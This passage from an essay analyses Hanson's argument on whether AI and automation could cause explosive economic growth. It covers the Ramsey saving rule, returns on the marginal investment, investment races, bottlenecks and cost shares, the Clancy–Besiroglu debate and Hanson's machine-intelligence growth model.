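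| 1905 | 1.3% | 0.9% | 4.3% | 50% | 9% | 25% |
| 1825 | 0.8% | 0.5% | 3.8% | 34% | 8% | 17% |
| 1750 | 0.0% | 0.4% | 3.0% | 13% | 6% | 7% |

Only the two growth rates in the table are historical data, and the model produces the rest. The growth rates come from more than 100 countries in 1995 but only two in 1750. Each value of r is 3% plus the growth rate beside it, so the table is not evidence that returns rose from 3% to 5%. The rise in s/i, from which Hanson extrapolates to fast growth around 2150, also depends on the assumed values of ρ and η.

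Combining the supply, division and accounting equations gives the total return at which savers would be willing to save a fraction s:

R = (ρ − ηn)/(i − ηs)

and the growth of consumption per head that goes with it:

g_c = (sρ − in)/(i − ηs)

With the 1995 values, the first formula gives 1.6% divided by 0.16, or 10%, and the second gives 0.32% divided by 0.16, or 2%.

Hanson's appendix and the journal version of the paper both contain two slips here. One is the condition for the supply curve to have its usual shape, which is given as ρ < ηn but should be ρ > ηn. If ρ < ηn and saving is below i/η, the formula gives a negative return. The main text uses the correct direction. It requires population growth to stay below about twice its 1995 rate of 1.4%, or 2.8%, which is just under Hanson's 3% discount rate.

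The other slip is in the formula for g_c, which appears as s(ρ − n)/(i − ηs). When η is 1, this formula gives total growth, which for 1995 is 3.4% instead of 2%. Neither slip affects the paper's conclusions, but the printed growth formula doesn't match the table.

### A supply curve that is flat and then vertical

Since r = iR, the market return depends on saving only through the ratio s/i:

r = (ρ − ηn)/(1 − ηs/i)

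This is Hanson's supply curve of capital. With the 1995 values of ρ, η and n, it looks like this:

| s/i | Market return, r | Growth of consumption per head, g_c |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 2.1% | −0.9% |
| 50% | 3.2% | 0.2% |
| 68% | 5% | 2% |
| 80% | 8% | 5% |
| 90% | 16% | 13% |
| 95% | 32% | 29% |
| 99% | 160% | 157% |

On the left of the curve, a small increase in the return leads people to save much more. Doubling s/i from 25% to 50% takes only 1.1 percentage points more return. Hanson calls this the slow growth mode. In this mode, technology that creates more good investment projects mainly raises the amount people save, and the return stays close to a level that depends on impatience and population growth.

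On the right, saving has almost reached its limit, and the effect of better technology is almost entirely to raise the return. As s/i rises from 90% to 95%, the return doubles from 16% to 32%. This is the fast mode, in which growth can rise about as fast as technology raises the return.

The curve is smooth between the slow and fast growth modes, and the 1995 economy was already on the part where it begins to bend. That part looks flat mainly in comparison with what comes later.

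An example with 30% growth shows why saving has a limit. If i is one half and consumption per head grows 30% a year, savers require a market return of 33%, so the total return must be 66%. Every 100 units of capital then yield 66 units a year. The capital stock has to grow by 31.4 units to keep up with consumption per head and population, which leaves 34.6 units for people to consume. Saving is therefore 48% of the yield. At higher returns, this share gets closer to i/η, which is 50% here, but never passes it.

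The flat part of the curve is less secure than the vertical limit, because it requires ρ to be larger than ηn. This condition fails if η is 1.6, ρ is 1% and population growth n is Hanson's 1.4%, since ηn is then 2.2%. In that case the saving fraction is above i/η and falls towards it as the return rises. If i is one half, saving falls from 39% at a total return of 10% to 32% at a total return of 100%. The curve therefore slopes the other way, with no long stretch on which better technology mostly raises saving. But saving still settles at i/η, and consumption growth of 30% still requires a market return of 49%.

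Hanson's curve also describes steady growth, and the return can stay far from it for a long time. Ramsey pointed out that the demand for capital concerns the whole stock, while savers decide only how fast to add to it. At any moment, past saving determines the size of the stock and technology determines what it earns. The interest rate can therefore "greatly exceed the reward ultimately necessary to induce abstinence", perhaps for centuries, while saving slowly catches up. A sudden improvement in technology would raise the return at once, without any change in how much people save. Growth would then speed up as owners reinvested part of the higher yield.

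### The three conditions for a singularity

Hanson finds that consumption per head can grow very fast only if three conditions hold. Investment has to benefit people who did not invest, the saving fraction has to be close to i/η, and the total return on the worst project anyone undertakes has to become very large.

The condition about saving sounds the most demanding, because Hanson writes that savings "must be carefully balanced near the internality parameter". In fact nobody has to balance anything. The Ramsey rule makes consumption per head grow at (iR − ρ)/η. Adding population growth and dividing by R gives the saving fraction:

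s = i/η − (ρ/η − n)/R

As R rises, the last term approaches zero and s approaches i/η. With Hanson's values, saving is 34% when R is 10%, 42% when R is 20% and 48% when R is 66%. So the second condition follows from the third, as long as people save according to the rule.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ramsey and Intergenerational Welfare Economics* (2019) derives a special case of the same formula, for an economy with a constant return, no population growth and investors who receive the whole yield. The saving fraction is then (r − ρ)/(ηr). At a return of 5%, Hanson's values (ρ = 3%, η = 1) give 40%, which is within the range China has reached. With the same η and a discount rate of only 0.1%, the fraction is 98%, which the encyclopedia calls outlandish. But at a return of 100%, even savers with a 3% discount rate would save 97%. When η is 1, these savers consume 3% of their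 wealth each year whatever it earns, so a very high return leaves most of the yield for investment.

The condition that investment must benefit outsiders comes from the limit on saving. If the saving rate approaches i/η, then i cannot exceed η, because nobody can save more than their whole income. When η is 1, this means that investors must not receive more than the whole yield of their projects, as they would if part of their profit came at other people's expense. But the condition is about benefit to outsiders only when η is 1. If η is 1.6, the average of the estimates, i can be as high as 1.6, and investments that do outsiders considerable net harm would still meet the condition i ≤ η.

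If i exceeds η, the equations conflict at high returns. For example, if i is 1.2, η is 1 and the total return is 10%, investors see a market return of 12% and want their consumption to grow 9% a year. With population growth, total consumption would then grow 10.4% a year. But capital that yields 10% a year cannot grow faster than 10%. If consumption kept growing faster than capital, it would eventually exceed output, so no steady path satisfies all four equations.

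This problem is different from slow growth. People in this economy want to save too much, and they could put far more effort into taking each other's customers than is good for anyone. Either i or R would have to fall before the economy could reach a steady path. A government could also lower i from 1.2 to 0.96 by taxing investors' returns at 20% and paying the revenue out to everyone, which would make a steady path possible again.

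A low internality is a greater obstacle to fast growth. If investors require a 33% return, projects must yield 33% in total when investors receive the whole yield, 66% when they receive half, and 330% when they receive a tenth. The condition i < η only sets an upper limit on i. Below that limit, the lower i is, the more productive a technology has to be.

The return on the worst project is therefore the condition that really restricts technology. Given the other equations, this condition follows from arithmetic as well as from behaviour. If saving cannot exceed i/η, total growth cannot exceed iR/η, so with Hanson's values, growth of 31.4% requires R to be at least 63%. The equations assume, however, that the worst project earns as much as the average one, which Hanson justifies by competition to start each project first. They also attribute all growth to investment, leaving out improvements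 that require no investment.

### Could people save too little?

Even a very high return produces no growth if owners consume all of it. People getting rich that quickly might seem likely to lose interest in saving.

Trammell and Korinek show that under the Ramsey rule this cannot stop growth from accelerating, provided that the return keeps rising and η stays below some fixed number. In their example the return grows at a constant rate b from its starting level r₀. A dollar invested at the start and left to compound for t years becomes

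exp[(r₀/b)(e^(bt) − 1)]

dollars, where exp[x] means e to the power x. That is an exponential inside an exponential. The rule makes consumption grow in proportion to this quantity raised to the power 1/η, apart from a steady drag of ρ/η a year from impatience. Raising a double exponential to a fixed power leaves it a double exponential, so consumption growth accelerates too.

Suppose the return starts at 10% and rises by a relative 3% each year, reaching 45% after 50 years. A dollar invested at the start grows to about $110,000 by then. With η at 2 and ρ at 1%, consumption per head is then about 260 times its initial level and growing at 22% a year.

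A larger η delays fast growth without preventing it. With the same path of returns and the same discount rate, consumption growth reaches 30% after 38 years if η is 1, 60 years if η is 2, and 113 years if η is 10. To prevent acceleration, saving would have to fall in inverse proportion to the return, but under the rule it stays near i/η, a fixed fraction.

The proof would not guarantee 30% growth if the return rose only to some limit. At a constant return of 40%, savers with an η of 2 would let their consumption grow by 19.5% a year, and savers with an η of 10 by only 3.9%.

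It also allows an exception: growth can stop accelerating if η rises without limit as people get richer. Ramsey's own theory had this feature. He assumed that there is a greatest possible rate of enjoyment, which he called Bliss, and in an illustration he placed it at a family income of £5,000 a year, ten times the £500 he used as an example income. If the value of an extra pound falls in a straight line to zero at Bliss, η is 1 at half the Bliss level of consumption, 9 at 90% of it, and 99 at 99%. At a return of 60%, with ρ at 1%, consumption would grow by 59%, 6.6% and 0.6% a year at those three points.

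This result requires people to come so close to having everything they want that further consumption is nearly worthless. An upper limit on enjoyment isn't enough, because with any constant η above 1, people approach such a limit but never reach it, and their consumption keeps growing.

We don't know whether that would happen at a hundred times today's consumption. Most studies of η assume it is the same at every income, and Acland and Greenberg found no significant differences between places or periods, but none of their data come from people nearly that rich. Ramsey also noted that inventions create new wants, which would raise the level of consumption at which people are satisfied.

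Automation could also move income between people who save different amounts. Trammell and Korinek cite research finding that people who live mainly on wages save less than people who live mainly on capital income, so a shift towards capital income would raise saving. They also cite models in which retired people with high discount rates own most of the capital, which would lower saving. In their proof, neither effect can stop the acceleration as long as some owners follow the rule with a bounded η, because those owners' wealth outgrows everybody else's.

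Actual households may save more in a fast-growing economy than the rule predicts. Carroll and Weil found that American households with predictably faster income growth saved more, whereas standard theory says they should save less now because they will be richer later. They suggest habit as an explanation. People who judge their standard of living against what they are used to will raise their consumption only gradually when their income jumps.

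Habits can also lower the return that savers require in steady growth. In one common version, satisfaction depends on consumption divided by the habitual level raised to a power between zero and one. If that power is one half and η is 2, the required return rises by 1.5 points for each point of growth instead of 2. With ρ at 1%, savers would then require a 46% return at 30% growth, compared with 61% without habits. Even if savers cared only about the ratio of consumption to the habitual level, the required return would still rise by one point for each point of growth.

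### Investors who do not follow the rule

The Ramsey rule describes people who choose freely how much to consume and who save to consume later. Much of the world's investment might come from organisations or people who don't fit that description.

A state can invest regardless of the return. Ramsey observed that in a socialist state the interest rate would help planners use existing capital wisely, but would not directly guide how much to save. With Hanson's values, households save only 48% of the yield, so they need a total return of 66% to reach 30% growth of consumption per head. A government that forced 90% of the yield to be reinvested could reach the same growth with a total return of 35%, about half as much.

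Rivalry could have the same effect without any central plan. Suppose capital earns 20% a year and investors keep all of it. Most owners have an η of 2 and a discount rate of 1%, so their wealth grows by 9.5% a year. One group of states or firms begins with 1% of all capital and reinvests everything it earns, perhaps because each member fears falling behind the others. Its wealth grows by 20% a year, and it owns half of the world's capital after about 44 years. The economy's growth rate rises from 9.5% towards 20%, even though the return on capital hasn't changed.

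With Hanson's values of ρ and η, the same process would take about 150 years, because ordinary savers would already be reinvesting most of their income. A firm's policy of reinvesting its profits is also not enough by itself, because its shareholders can sell some of their shares and spend the money. Someone else must then be willing to save enough to buy those shares. The firm escapes the rule only if its owners are willing to let their wealth grow without spending it.

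Some people may accept a monetary return lower than ρ + ηg_c because they value wealth for its own sake as well as for what it can buy. *Resolving New Keynesian Anomalies with Wealth in the Utility Function* models savers of this kind. A billionaire whose fortune grows by 30% a year while household spending grows by 2% may be an example. How far this would lower the required return depends on how much people still value additional wealth once they have a great deal of it.

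The rule also concerns each saver's own consumption, which need not grow as fast as the average. If every new generation starts adult life much richer than the last, average consumption can grow very fast while each person's rises slowly. Ramsey considered a society of this kind, in which people care nothing for their heirs, begin work without capital and spend all their savings before they die. If consumption grew by 5% a year over each person's life, savers with Hanson's values would require a return of only 8%, however fast the average grew. But if machines did nearly all the work, wages might not give the young their higher starting incomes, and the money would then have to come from gifts, inheritance or the state.

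People who expect to be rich but cannot borrow against their future incomes are another exception. They would like to consume more now, but without credit their impatience doesn't affect the interest rate. Asset owners determine the return, and over time the most patient of them come to own the largest share. In Ramsey's model of families with different discount rates, the thrifty eventually live in Bliss and the improvident at bare subsistence.

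Hanson's conclusions depend on savers' preferences staying the same, and he offered an evolutionary reason to think they would. A child carries half of a parent's genes, so natural selection should have favoured parents who valued resources for a child one generation later half as much as resources for themselves now. Hanson (1999), in *RE: Savings in a Fast-Growth Economy*, took a generation to be about 25 years, which gives a discount rate of 2.8% a year. In the 1998 paper, he argued that selection also favours an η of 1, at least for risks that affect all copies of a gene together.

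The evidence for these two numbers is weak. Estimates of the discount rate run from about zero to 43%, and the average estimate of η is well above 1. Evolution also cannot have shaped the preferences of states, companies or other investors that do not inherit them through genes. Hanson allowed that interest rates could fall below about 3% if people's sense of time changed.

An error in the discount rate, ρ, would matter little to the argument about explosive growth, because ρ is such a small part of the required return. But if future savers had a much lower η, they would accept a much lower return. With η at 0.5 and ρ at 3%, they would accept 18% while their consumption grew by 30% a year. If η were zero, they wouldn't care when they consumed, and would accept 3% at any growth rate.

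An economy that grows only by reinvestment would still need a total return of at least 31.4%, including 1.4% for population growth. The market return could therefore be as low as 18% only if investors received no more than 57% of what their investments yielded.

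## Why the return must rise on the worst investment, not only the best

The return savers can get depends on the worst project that anyone still funds, however high a return they demand. From this, Hanson argues that a few excellent investments cannot make the economy grow explosively. Few investors hold a long-term right to carry out a future project, so a project that is expected to earn more than the market return attracts rivals, who start it earlier and earlier until the extra return is gone. The average project then earns no more than the worst one. A technology that greatly improves some projects but not the worst therefore leaves both the market return and growth nearly unchanged.

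In ordinary price theory, the worst project that gets funded sets the market return. Suppose a year's saving pays for a hundred projects of equal size, with expected returns from 50% down to 8%. The owner of the best project does not have to offer lenders 50%, because the lenders' alternative is to fund something like the hundredth project. Everyone can therefore borrow at about 8%. If a technology doubles the return on only the ten best projects, the hundredth still returns 8%, so the market rate stays at about 8%.

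Now suppose that half of the hundred projects pay less than 12%, and that the technology adds fifty new ones paying 20%. If people save no more than before, the new projects displace the worst fifty, and the market return rises to at least 12%. In Hanson's slow growth mode, people would mostly save more instead, and the extra saving would raise growth. Either way, the effect depends on how many good projects there are, and hardly on how good the very best are.

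### The race to be first

Suppose a project costs 100 whenever someone starts it. It would bring in 5 this year, and that income rises 3% a year because its market is growing. Investors discount future income at 8%. If someone starts the project today, its income is worth 5/(0.08 − 0.03), or 100, which just covers the cost.

An investor with the sole right to the project would wait. For each year of delay, the investor saves 8 in interest on the 100 and at first gives up only 5 of income. The best time to start is when the income reaches 8, after about 16 years. The project is then worth 160 and still costs 100. The gain of 60, discounted to today, is worth about 17.

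Without such a right, an investor who plans to start in year 16 will lose the project to someone who starts in year 15, who will lose it to someone who starts in year 14, and so on back to today. Rivals therefore start at once and gain nothing, and the project earns 8% a year instead of the 11% it would have earned after the wait.

If a technology doubles the project's income at every date, and investors see this coming, someone starts the project 23 years earlier and it still earns 8%. This is why Hanson thinks a technology that greatly improves a moderate number of projects "may have no effect on growth rates or on rates of return", provided, he adds, that investors anticipate it. If the income doubles unexpectedly, the project is worth 200, and whoever starts it first makes 100, minus what they spent to be first. A sudden breakthrough can produce large windfalls, but only until investors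 have taken up the projects it made possible.

The economist Yoram Barzel worked out the logic of these races in 1968. Abramowicz explains in *Patent Auctions* that Barzel's inventors start as soon as they expect an innovation to cover its cost, including a normal return, because anyone who waits longer will be too late. Haddock applies the idea to land in *First Possession Versus Optimal Timing*. A farmer's labour and equipment are worth 200 a year in the East. Their value on an empty plot in the West rises by 10 a year and will reach 200 in some future year, which is about when the farmer should move. But if the plot belongs to whoever occupies it first, and the discount rate is 10%, somebody will occupy it ten years too soon, and the losses of those ten years will exactly cancel the later surplus.

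*Innovation and imitation incentives in dynamic duopoly* (Billette de Villemeur, Ruble and Versaevel, 2014) shows that two firms facing a growing market may each hold back, hoping the other will invest first, instead of racing to invest. This is more likely when demand is very uncertain. Hanson's argument assumes that a firm gains little by investing second. Where a latecomer can cheaply copy the pioneer, firms may put off a good project for years while its return stays high.

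### Patents, platforms and benefits to others

Patents seem to contradict the premise that investors lack long-term rights. In *The Nature and Function of the Patent System*, Kitch compares a patent to a miner's claim on public land. A patent gives its owner the exclusive right to develop an invention, often long before the invention is worth much. Under the American rules Kitch describes, an applicant had to show that an invention worked, but not that it worked well, and anyone who filed late risked losing the patent. In Kitch's list of major inventions, xerography was patentable in 1937 and reached the market in 1950.

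Critics answered that inventors would race for the patent. In the example, the right to choose the starting date is worth 17 today, so rivals will spend up to 17 to win it. An investor who spends 17 on the right and 100 on the project earns 8% overall, as before. Hanson makes a similar argument about dominant companies. Microsoft's position in personal computers let it make investments that nobody else could, but it had won that position in an open race, where competitors tried harder because the prize was so large. A government can avoid the waste of a race by auctioning the right, as the United States has done with minerals on its continental shelf, but the winner still pays 17 and earns 8%.

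So competition holds investors to the market return in all these cases, but the total return to society can be higher. Suppose a patent lasts 20 years from the start of the project, and afterwards anyone can use the invention for free. Rivals wait to start until 20 years of income will cover the cost, which happens after about 15 years, very close to when a sole owner would start. The investor still earns 8%, but the project's total return, counting the gains to everyone forever, is about 11%. Almost the whole gain of 17 survives and goes to the public. Duffy (2004) argues in *Rethinking the Prospect Theory of Patents* that this applies to patent races in general, because rivals compete to get a patent early, which also makes it expire early.

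Early entry can also benefit society. Barzel assumed that inventors receive the full social benefit of their inventions, and called the assumption "quite strong". If outsiders gain as much as the investor earns, the project in the example yields a total of 13% when it starts today, and the best date to start it was seven years ago. Abramowicz reads the evidence as showing that inventions generally bring large benefits to outsiders. In that case the race makes up for part of a delay, and superb projects can add to growth even though nobody earns more than the market return on them.

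Hanson's appendix allows for long-term rights by lowering the internality, the investor's share of the total return. But his conclusion depends less on the race than his essay suggests. Suppose there is no race, and a tenth of the world's capital is in superb projects that earn 100% a year under permanent rights, while the rest earns 8%. The average return is 17%. If the superb projects cannot take any more money, their owners have to reinvest the profits at 8%. Even if nobody consumes, growth falls from 17% to under 11% within ten years and then sinks towards 8%. For superb projects to keep growth high, their number must grow in proportion to the whole economy, and they will soon be the projects at the margin.

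### Bottlenecks and cost shares

A single kind of project could raise the return on the worst investment if it could absorb all the world's saving at 30%, because nobody would then fund anything that paid less. So Hanson's conclusion that, to raise that return, a technology must improve almost all forms of capital doesn't strictly follow. But the product of any one kind of investment is useful only in combination with other things, and those become bottlenecks.

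In Hanson's example, if generating electricity cost almost nothing, the economy would gain little in the short term, because consumers pay mostly for transporting it. The price of computers had fallen very quickly by 1998, but the cost of training people who understood both computers and the businesses that might use them had not.

An input's share of total costs indicates how much improving that input can raise output. In a Cobb-Douglas economy, the standard case described earlier, output is proportional to the input's productivity raised to the power of its cost share. Making an input with a 3% share ten times as productive raises output by about 7%, because 10 to the power 0.03 is about 1.07. Doing the same for labour, which has a 65% share, raises output about 4.5-fold.

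The gains are smaller when inputs are strong complements, meaning that more of one is a poor substitute for another. If σ is the elasticity of substitution, s the input's initial cost share and m the factor by which its productivity rises, output is multiplied by

[s × m^((σ−1)/σ) + 1 − s]^(σ/(σ−1))

provided that the quantities of all inputs stay fixed.

| Elasticity of substitution, σ | Input with 3% share, ten times as productive | Labour with 65% share, ten times as productive | Labour, infinitely productive |
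|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | +7% | 4.5-fold | no limit |
| 0.5 | +2.8% | 2.4-fold | 2.9-fold |
| 0.3 | +1.3% | 1.6-fold | 1.6-fold |

Each further improvement to the same input raises output by less. With σ at 0.5, the first tenfold improvement in the minor input cuts its cost share from 3% to 0.3%, and the next tenfold improvement adds only 0.3% to output. In a related effect that economists call Baumol's cost disease, activities that improve quickly become cheap and shrink as a share of the economy, while those that improve slowly come to dominate it. Computing is the standard example. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) quotes the growth economist Charles Jones, who points out that nobody has become 100 million times more productive, even though an ordinary desk now holds roughly 100 million times the computing power of the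 best machines of the early 1970s.

### Is replacing labour broad enough?

Six years after his essay on explosive growth, Hanson forecast that "uploads" (human brains scanned and simulated in detail on computers) or some similar technology would start a new mode of far faster growth. This seemed to contradict the essay's conclusion that no single technology was likely to push the economy quickly into fast growth. Hal Finney (2004) asked how the two fitted together in *Robin Hanson*, a post to the extropy-chat mailing list.

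Hanson wrote in his forecast that he found it hard to explain a new growth mode by space colonisation or new energy sources, because people spend only a small part of their income on land and energy. About 70% of world income pays for human labour, so a technology that makes labour cheap could have a huge effect. Labour's share in the United States is now nearer 57%. In a Cobb-Douglas economy, making labour ten times as productive multiplies output by 5 if labour's share is 70% and by 3.7 if it is 57%, which is still a large gain.

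More productive labour also meets Hanson's test that the return must rise on the worst investment. When labour becomes ten times as productive, the existing machines and buildings have ten times the effective staff. The return on capital before depreciation, about 13% in the United States, would rise to between 58% and 75% across the three elasticities in the table. Making the 3% input ten times as productive would raise the return by less than one percentage point. After labour improves, the remaining bottleneck is capital, and people can build more of it. If capital also grows tenfold, so does output, whatever the elasticity.

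That settles the question of breadth for a technology that can do everything workers do, but not how quickly it would spread. In 1998 Hanson stressed that the world economy takes a long time to absorb even very broadly useful inventions such as the computer. Yet in one illustration in the 2004 forecast, growth rises from 8% to 150% a year within three years. One way to reconcile the two is that computers needed skilled people to find uses for them, and uploads would be skilled people. But factories, laws and supply chains would still take time to change.

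### When machines can do most tasks but not all

The most detailed recent case for slow growth concerns machines that replace only part of human work. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) treat production as a long list of tasks, each of them essential, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.3 between them. They call the tasks that hold output back "weak links". If machines become infinitely productive at tasks with a cost share of s, and nothing else changes, output is multiplied by

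(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ))

Software accounts for about 2% of American output. Infinitely productive software would raise output by about 2% if the elasticity of substitution, σ, were 0.5, and by less than 1% if it were 0.3, the value Jones and Tonetti prefer. They put cognitive work at a third of output. If machines did all of it, output would rise by only about 18% with σ at 0.3. The gain depends heavily on σ. Output would rise by 50% with σ at 0.5 and more than triple with σ at 0.75.

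The 18% figure also excludes anything the displaced workers could produce in other jobs. If they all moved into the remaining human jobs and did them as well as the people already there, output would rise by 48%. If the capital used for other tasks then doubled too, output would be 2.4 times its original level, though both of these would still be one-time gains.

Jones and Tonetti also simulate automation that continues for decades and speeds up research. When machines improve at the rate typical of American business since 1950, growth rises only from 2% to 2.5% a year by 2075. When machines everywhere improve as fast as they do in the computer industry, growth approaches 10% by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people. If people must do 3% of tasks forever, growth eventually falls to 0.5% a year, the assumed rate at which people get better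 at their work.

These simulations rely on ChatGPT's estimate of how many tasks machines have taken over since 1950, a step Jones and Tonetti call "heroic". They estimate that machines have improved 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people across private business. If automation went half as fast as ChatGPT reported, the gap would be only 0.1 points. Bayesian Investor argues in *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) that automation will come sooner than any of the scenarios allow, and expects growth of at least 30% by 2040.

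So it matters a great deal whether some tasks will always need people. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) borrows a definition from the economist Pascual Restrepo, in which a task is a bottleneck if unlimited growth in output requires unlimited growth in either the amount of that task or the value of a little more of it. The paper suggests that physical work is the most likely case. If there is even one essential physical task that machines can never do, people will keep working however much computing power there is. The paper assumes, but does not show, that such tasks exist.

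Bottlenecks also attract investment. When one task holds back everything else, automating it is the most valuable project, even though one more machine for the tasks already automated may be worth very little. In *Data-Driven Automation* (2026), Farboodi, Koh and Xia model an economy in which machines learn from the data their use produces. When tasks are complements in their model, capital flows towards the tasks with the least data, and automation keeps spreading until capital does all the work. According to *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), Tom Davidson and colleagues likewise find that a singularity is possible despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough. Jones himself does not rule out acceleration, but he argues in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) that it requires machines to take over the vast majority of weak links, which delays the large gains.

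### Clancy and Besiroglu on "a billion little bottlenecks"

The economist Matt Clancy and the AI researcher Tamay Besiroglu debated explosive growth in *The Great Inflection?*, published in the magazine *Asterisk* in June 2023. They defined it as growth of at least ten times the past century's rate, lasting for at least a decade. If AI could do most or all of the tasks that people do, Besiroglu thought explosive growth was 65% likely, while Clancy thought it was 10 to 20% likely.

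Clancy's main argument comes from a model by Aghion and colleagues, in which invention requires a huge number of tasks and none can be skipped. If machines take over half of the tasks and the displaced people move to the other half, progress is at most twice as fast. If machines take over 1% of tasks a year while each task gets 1% harder, the two effects cancel and growth stays at 2%. Clancy thinks this is roughly what happened in the twentieth century, when machines replaced dockworkers, assembly workers and human calculators and growth did not accelerate. For growth to explode, automation has to become either much faster or complete.

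Besiroglu replied that AI could raise output ten- or a hundredfold even if it only ever learned to do three quarters of all tasks, because displaced workers would move to the remaining quarter. In the task model, if all tasks are equally important, machines are infinitely productive at three quarters of them, and everyone works on the rest, output rises by a factor of 4^(1/(1−σ)). A tenfold gain requires an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 0.4, and a hundredfold gain requires 0.7. With Jones and Tonetti's value of 0.3, the gain is about sevenfold.

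A sevenfold gain over ten years is growth of about 22% a year, which meets the debate's definition of explosive growth. Over thirty years it is about 7% a year, and over a century it is 2%, the rate Clancy regards as normal. Much of the disagreement is therefore about speed. Besiroglu expected enough computing power to automate 90% of tasks to arrive no more than a few decades after enough to automate the first 20%. By the same formula, going from 20% to 90% would add about 16 percentage points a year to growth if it took twenty years and 10 points if it took thirty, which would be extraordinary but not quite explosive. These figures exclude any boost from faster research.

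Besiroglu argued that automation could go faster now than in the past because an AI able to do whatever a person can do might take over many tasks at once, while older machines each did one small piece of a job and made firms reorganise around them. Engineers also had to design each older machine, whereas spending more on computing power improves AI at many tasks together. Clancy pointed out that the computing power used to train AI had already grown 100-million-fold in a decade without any visible effect on economic growth, and that rising wages had always given firms a reason to automate the remaining tasks.

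Clancy expected "a billion little bottlenecks". Robots might be hard to build, and some materials scarce. An AI might have to learn certain jobs as slowly as an apprentice, because the data come from doing the work. Crops take time to grow, and diseases to develop. People may insist on human performers, teachers and judges, and many professions require a licence. Some intelligence would also go into contests that leave the world no richer, such as those between political parties or advertisers of rival products. In Hanson's terms, spending on these contests is investment with an internality above one.

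Besiroglu had answers to several of these obstacles. Researchers in a hurry could launch a hundred rocket designs at once instead of one a year, and simulations could replace some experiments. Governments would face strong pressure to relax rules that held back so much income. A scarce material would be a serious limit only if the economy could not do without it, nothing could replace it, and even a huge effort could not increase the supply about tenfold. Clancy found much of this speculative. He did not think any single obstacle would be decisive, but he worried about their combined effect. Sectors without obstacles would become cheap and shrink as a share of the economy, leaving mostly the sectors where intelligence helps least.

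Formal models don't yet settle this part of the argument. *GATE* (2025), a model of AI automation, includes fixed resources and tasks that complement each other, but it represents this complementarity with a single fixed number and leaves out rules that reserve certain jobs for people. Clancy's forecast is also hard to test, because his list of obstacles is long and another one is always possible. But the list does show what Besiroglu's case depends on, since cheap intelligence raises the return on the worst investment only if robots, materials, experiments and permits can expand along with it. By the end of the debate, Besiroglu thought that any probability between 25% and 75% was reasonable.

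## Fast growth led by technology rather than by the return on capital

Hanson argues from the return on capital that the economy grows slowly if the worst investment has a low return. On 18 March 1998, the day Hanson posted the first version of his argument, Dan Clemmensen replied on the same mailing list and described a way to grow fast that seems not to depend on that return. Some technologies make technologists more productive. Even if the world keeps spending the same share of its income on innovation, each year's effort then achieves more, including better tools for the next year.

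If better tools make researchers 10% more productive every year and ideas do not get harder to find, technology that now improves by 1% a year will improve by 2.6% a year after ten years, 6.7% after twenty and 17% after thirty. This acceleration does not require investors to earn a higher return. Clemmensen thought the return on innovation would also rise and draw in more money, but he admitted that this needed an "unsupported assumption" that technology would help innovators more than other workers.

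Within an hour, Hanson conceded that if productivity can improve very quickly while the return on capital stays low, his argument for a low return does not imply slow productivity growth.

This condition is hard to satisfy for a whole economy. Productivity growth of 17% a year would make people richer very quickly, and under the Ramsey rule savers with Hanson's preferences would then want a return of at least 20%. The return would rise after growth did, and because of it. It could stay low only if the gains hardly reached consumers. Clemmensen suggested something like this in his reply to Hanson the next day. He had been thinking of the growth of technical knowledge, and he suggested that explosive technical growth might coincide with slow economic growth because the newest technical products lose their value very quickly. Computers already came close to this. If their price halves every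 two years and annual spending on them stays the same, the number sold grows by 41% a year while the industry's revenue does not grow at all.

### Hanson's model of machine intelligence

Hanson, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, worked out what happens when such cheapening computers become able to do people's jobs. Output in his model depends on labour, computers and all other capital, each raised to a fixed power. Call the powers a_L, a_M and a_K. General technology improves at the rate g_A, the human population grows at the rate n, and the price of computers falls at the rate p. As long as computers are too expensive to replace workers, steady growth is

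g = (g_A + a_L n + a_M p) / (1 − a_K − a_M)

Once machine workers are cheap enough, they multiply until human labour is negligible compared with theirs. The formula stays the same, but a_L falls to zero and a_M rises by the same amount.

Hanson chose values he considered conservative. Population grows by 1.5% a year, general technology improves by 1% a year, and computer prices halve every two years, a rate of 34.7% a year. (From here on, all rates compound continuously, so growth of 45% means output rises by 57% in a year.) The last row of the table, which is not in his paper, applies the Ramsey rule with a discount rate of 3% and an η of 1, for investors who each consume a constant fraction of total output.

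| | Before machines replace workers | After |
|---|---|---|
| Power on labour, a_L | 0.25 | 0 |
| Power on computers, a_M | 0.02 | 0.27 |
| Power on other capital, a_K | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Top of the formula | 2.1% | 10.4% |
| Bottom of the formula | 0.48 | 0.23 |
| Growth, g | 4.3% | 45% |
| Output doubles in | 16 years | 18 months |
| Return savers require | 7.3% | 48% |

Most of the acceleration comes from the falling price of computers. If computer prices stayed constant, machines that took over all work would raise growth only from 2.9% to 4.3%. Once machines do all the work, the price decline affects an input with an exponent of 0.27 in the production function, up from 0.02 before, because labour itself then gets cheaper at 35% a year.

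The powers add up to 0.77 instead of one, so doubling every input less than doubles output. Hanson assumed this to keep growth steady. Raising all three powers by a fifth, and slowing general technology so that growth before the change stays the same, cuts the doubling time after the change from 18 months to less than six. If instead people insist on human service in some jobs and labour keeps a power of 0.05, output doubles every 27 months, which is still growth of 31% a year.

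The formula contains no interest rate, and savers' preferences do not affect growth. If η were 2 instead of 1, savers would require a return of 93% instead of 48%, but the economy would still grow at 45%, with less capital relative to output at every date. The high return in this model is therefore a result of fast growth. Technology sets the growth rate, savers require a high return because they see themselves getting richer, and capital becomes scarce enough to earn that return. Relative to output, the stock of other capital falls from nearly seven years' worth to about one.

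But the economy still needs a high return. To grow at 45% with a 48% return, it has to invest 73% of its output. With a lower return, it needs more capital per unit of output, and so more investment to keep that capital growing. At a return of about 33%, it would have to invest all of its output, leaving nothing for consumption. Hanson's model therefore contradicts the claim that a high return must come first, but supports the weaker claim that explosive growth and a high return go together.

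Hanson also tried a version of his model with many kinds of jobs, in which computers take over the easiest ones first. If people's advantage over computers is three times as large in the 75th-percentile job as in the 25th, machines could still go from doing a quarter of all kinds of jobs to three quarters in four years, provided output per person grew by 22% a year over that time.

### Learning by doing

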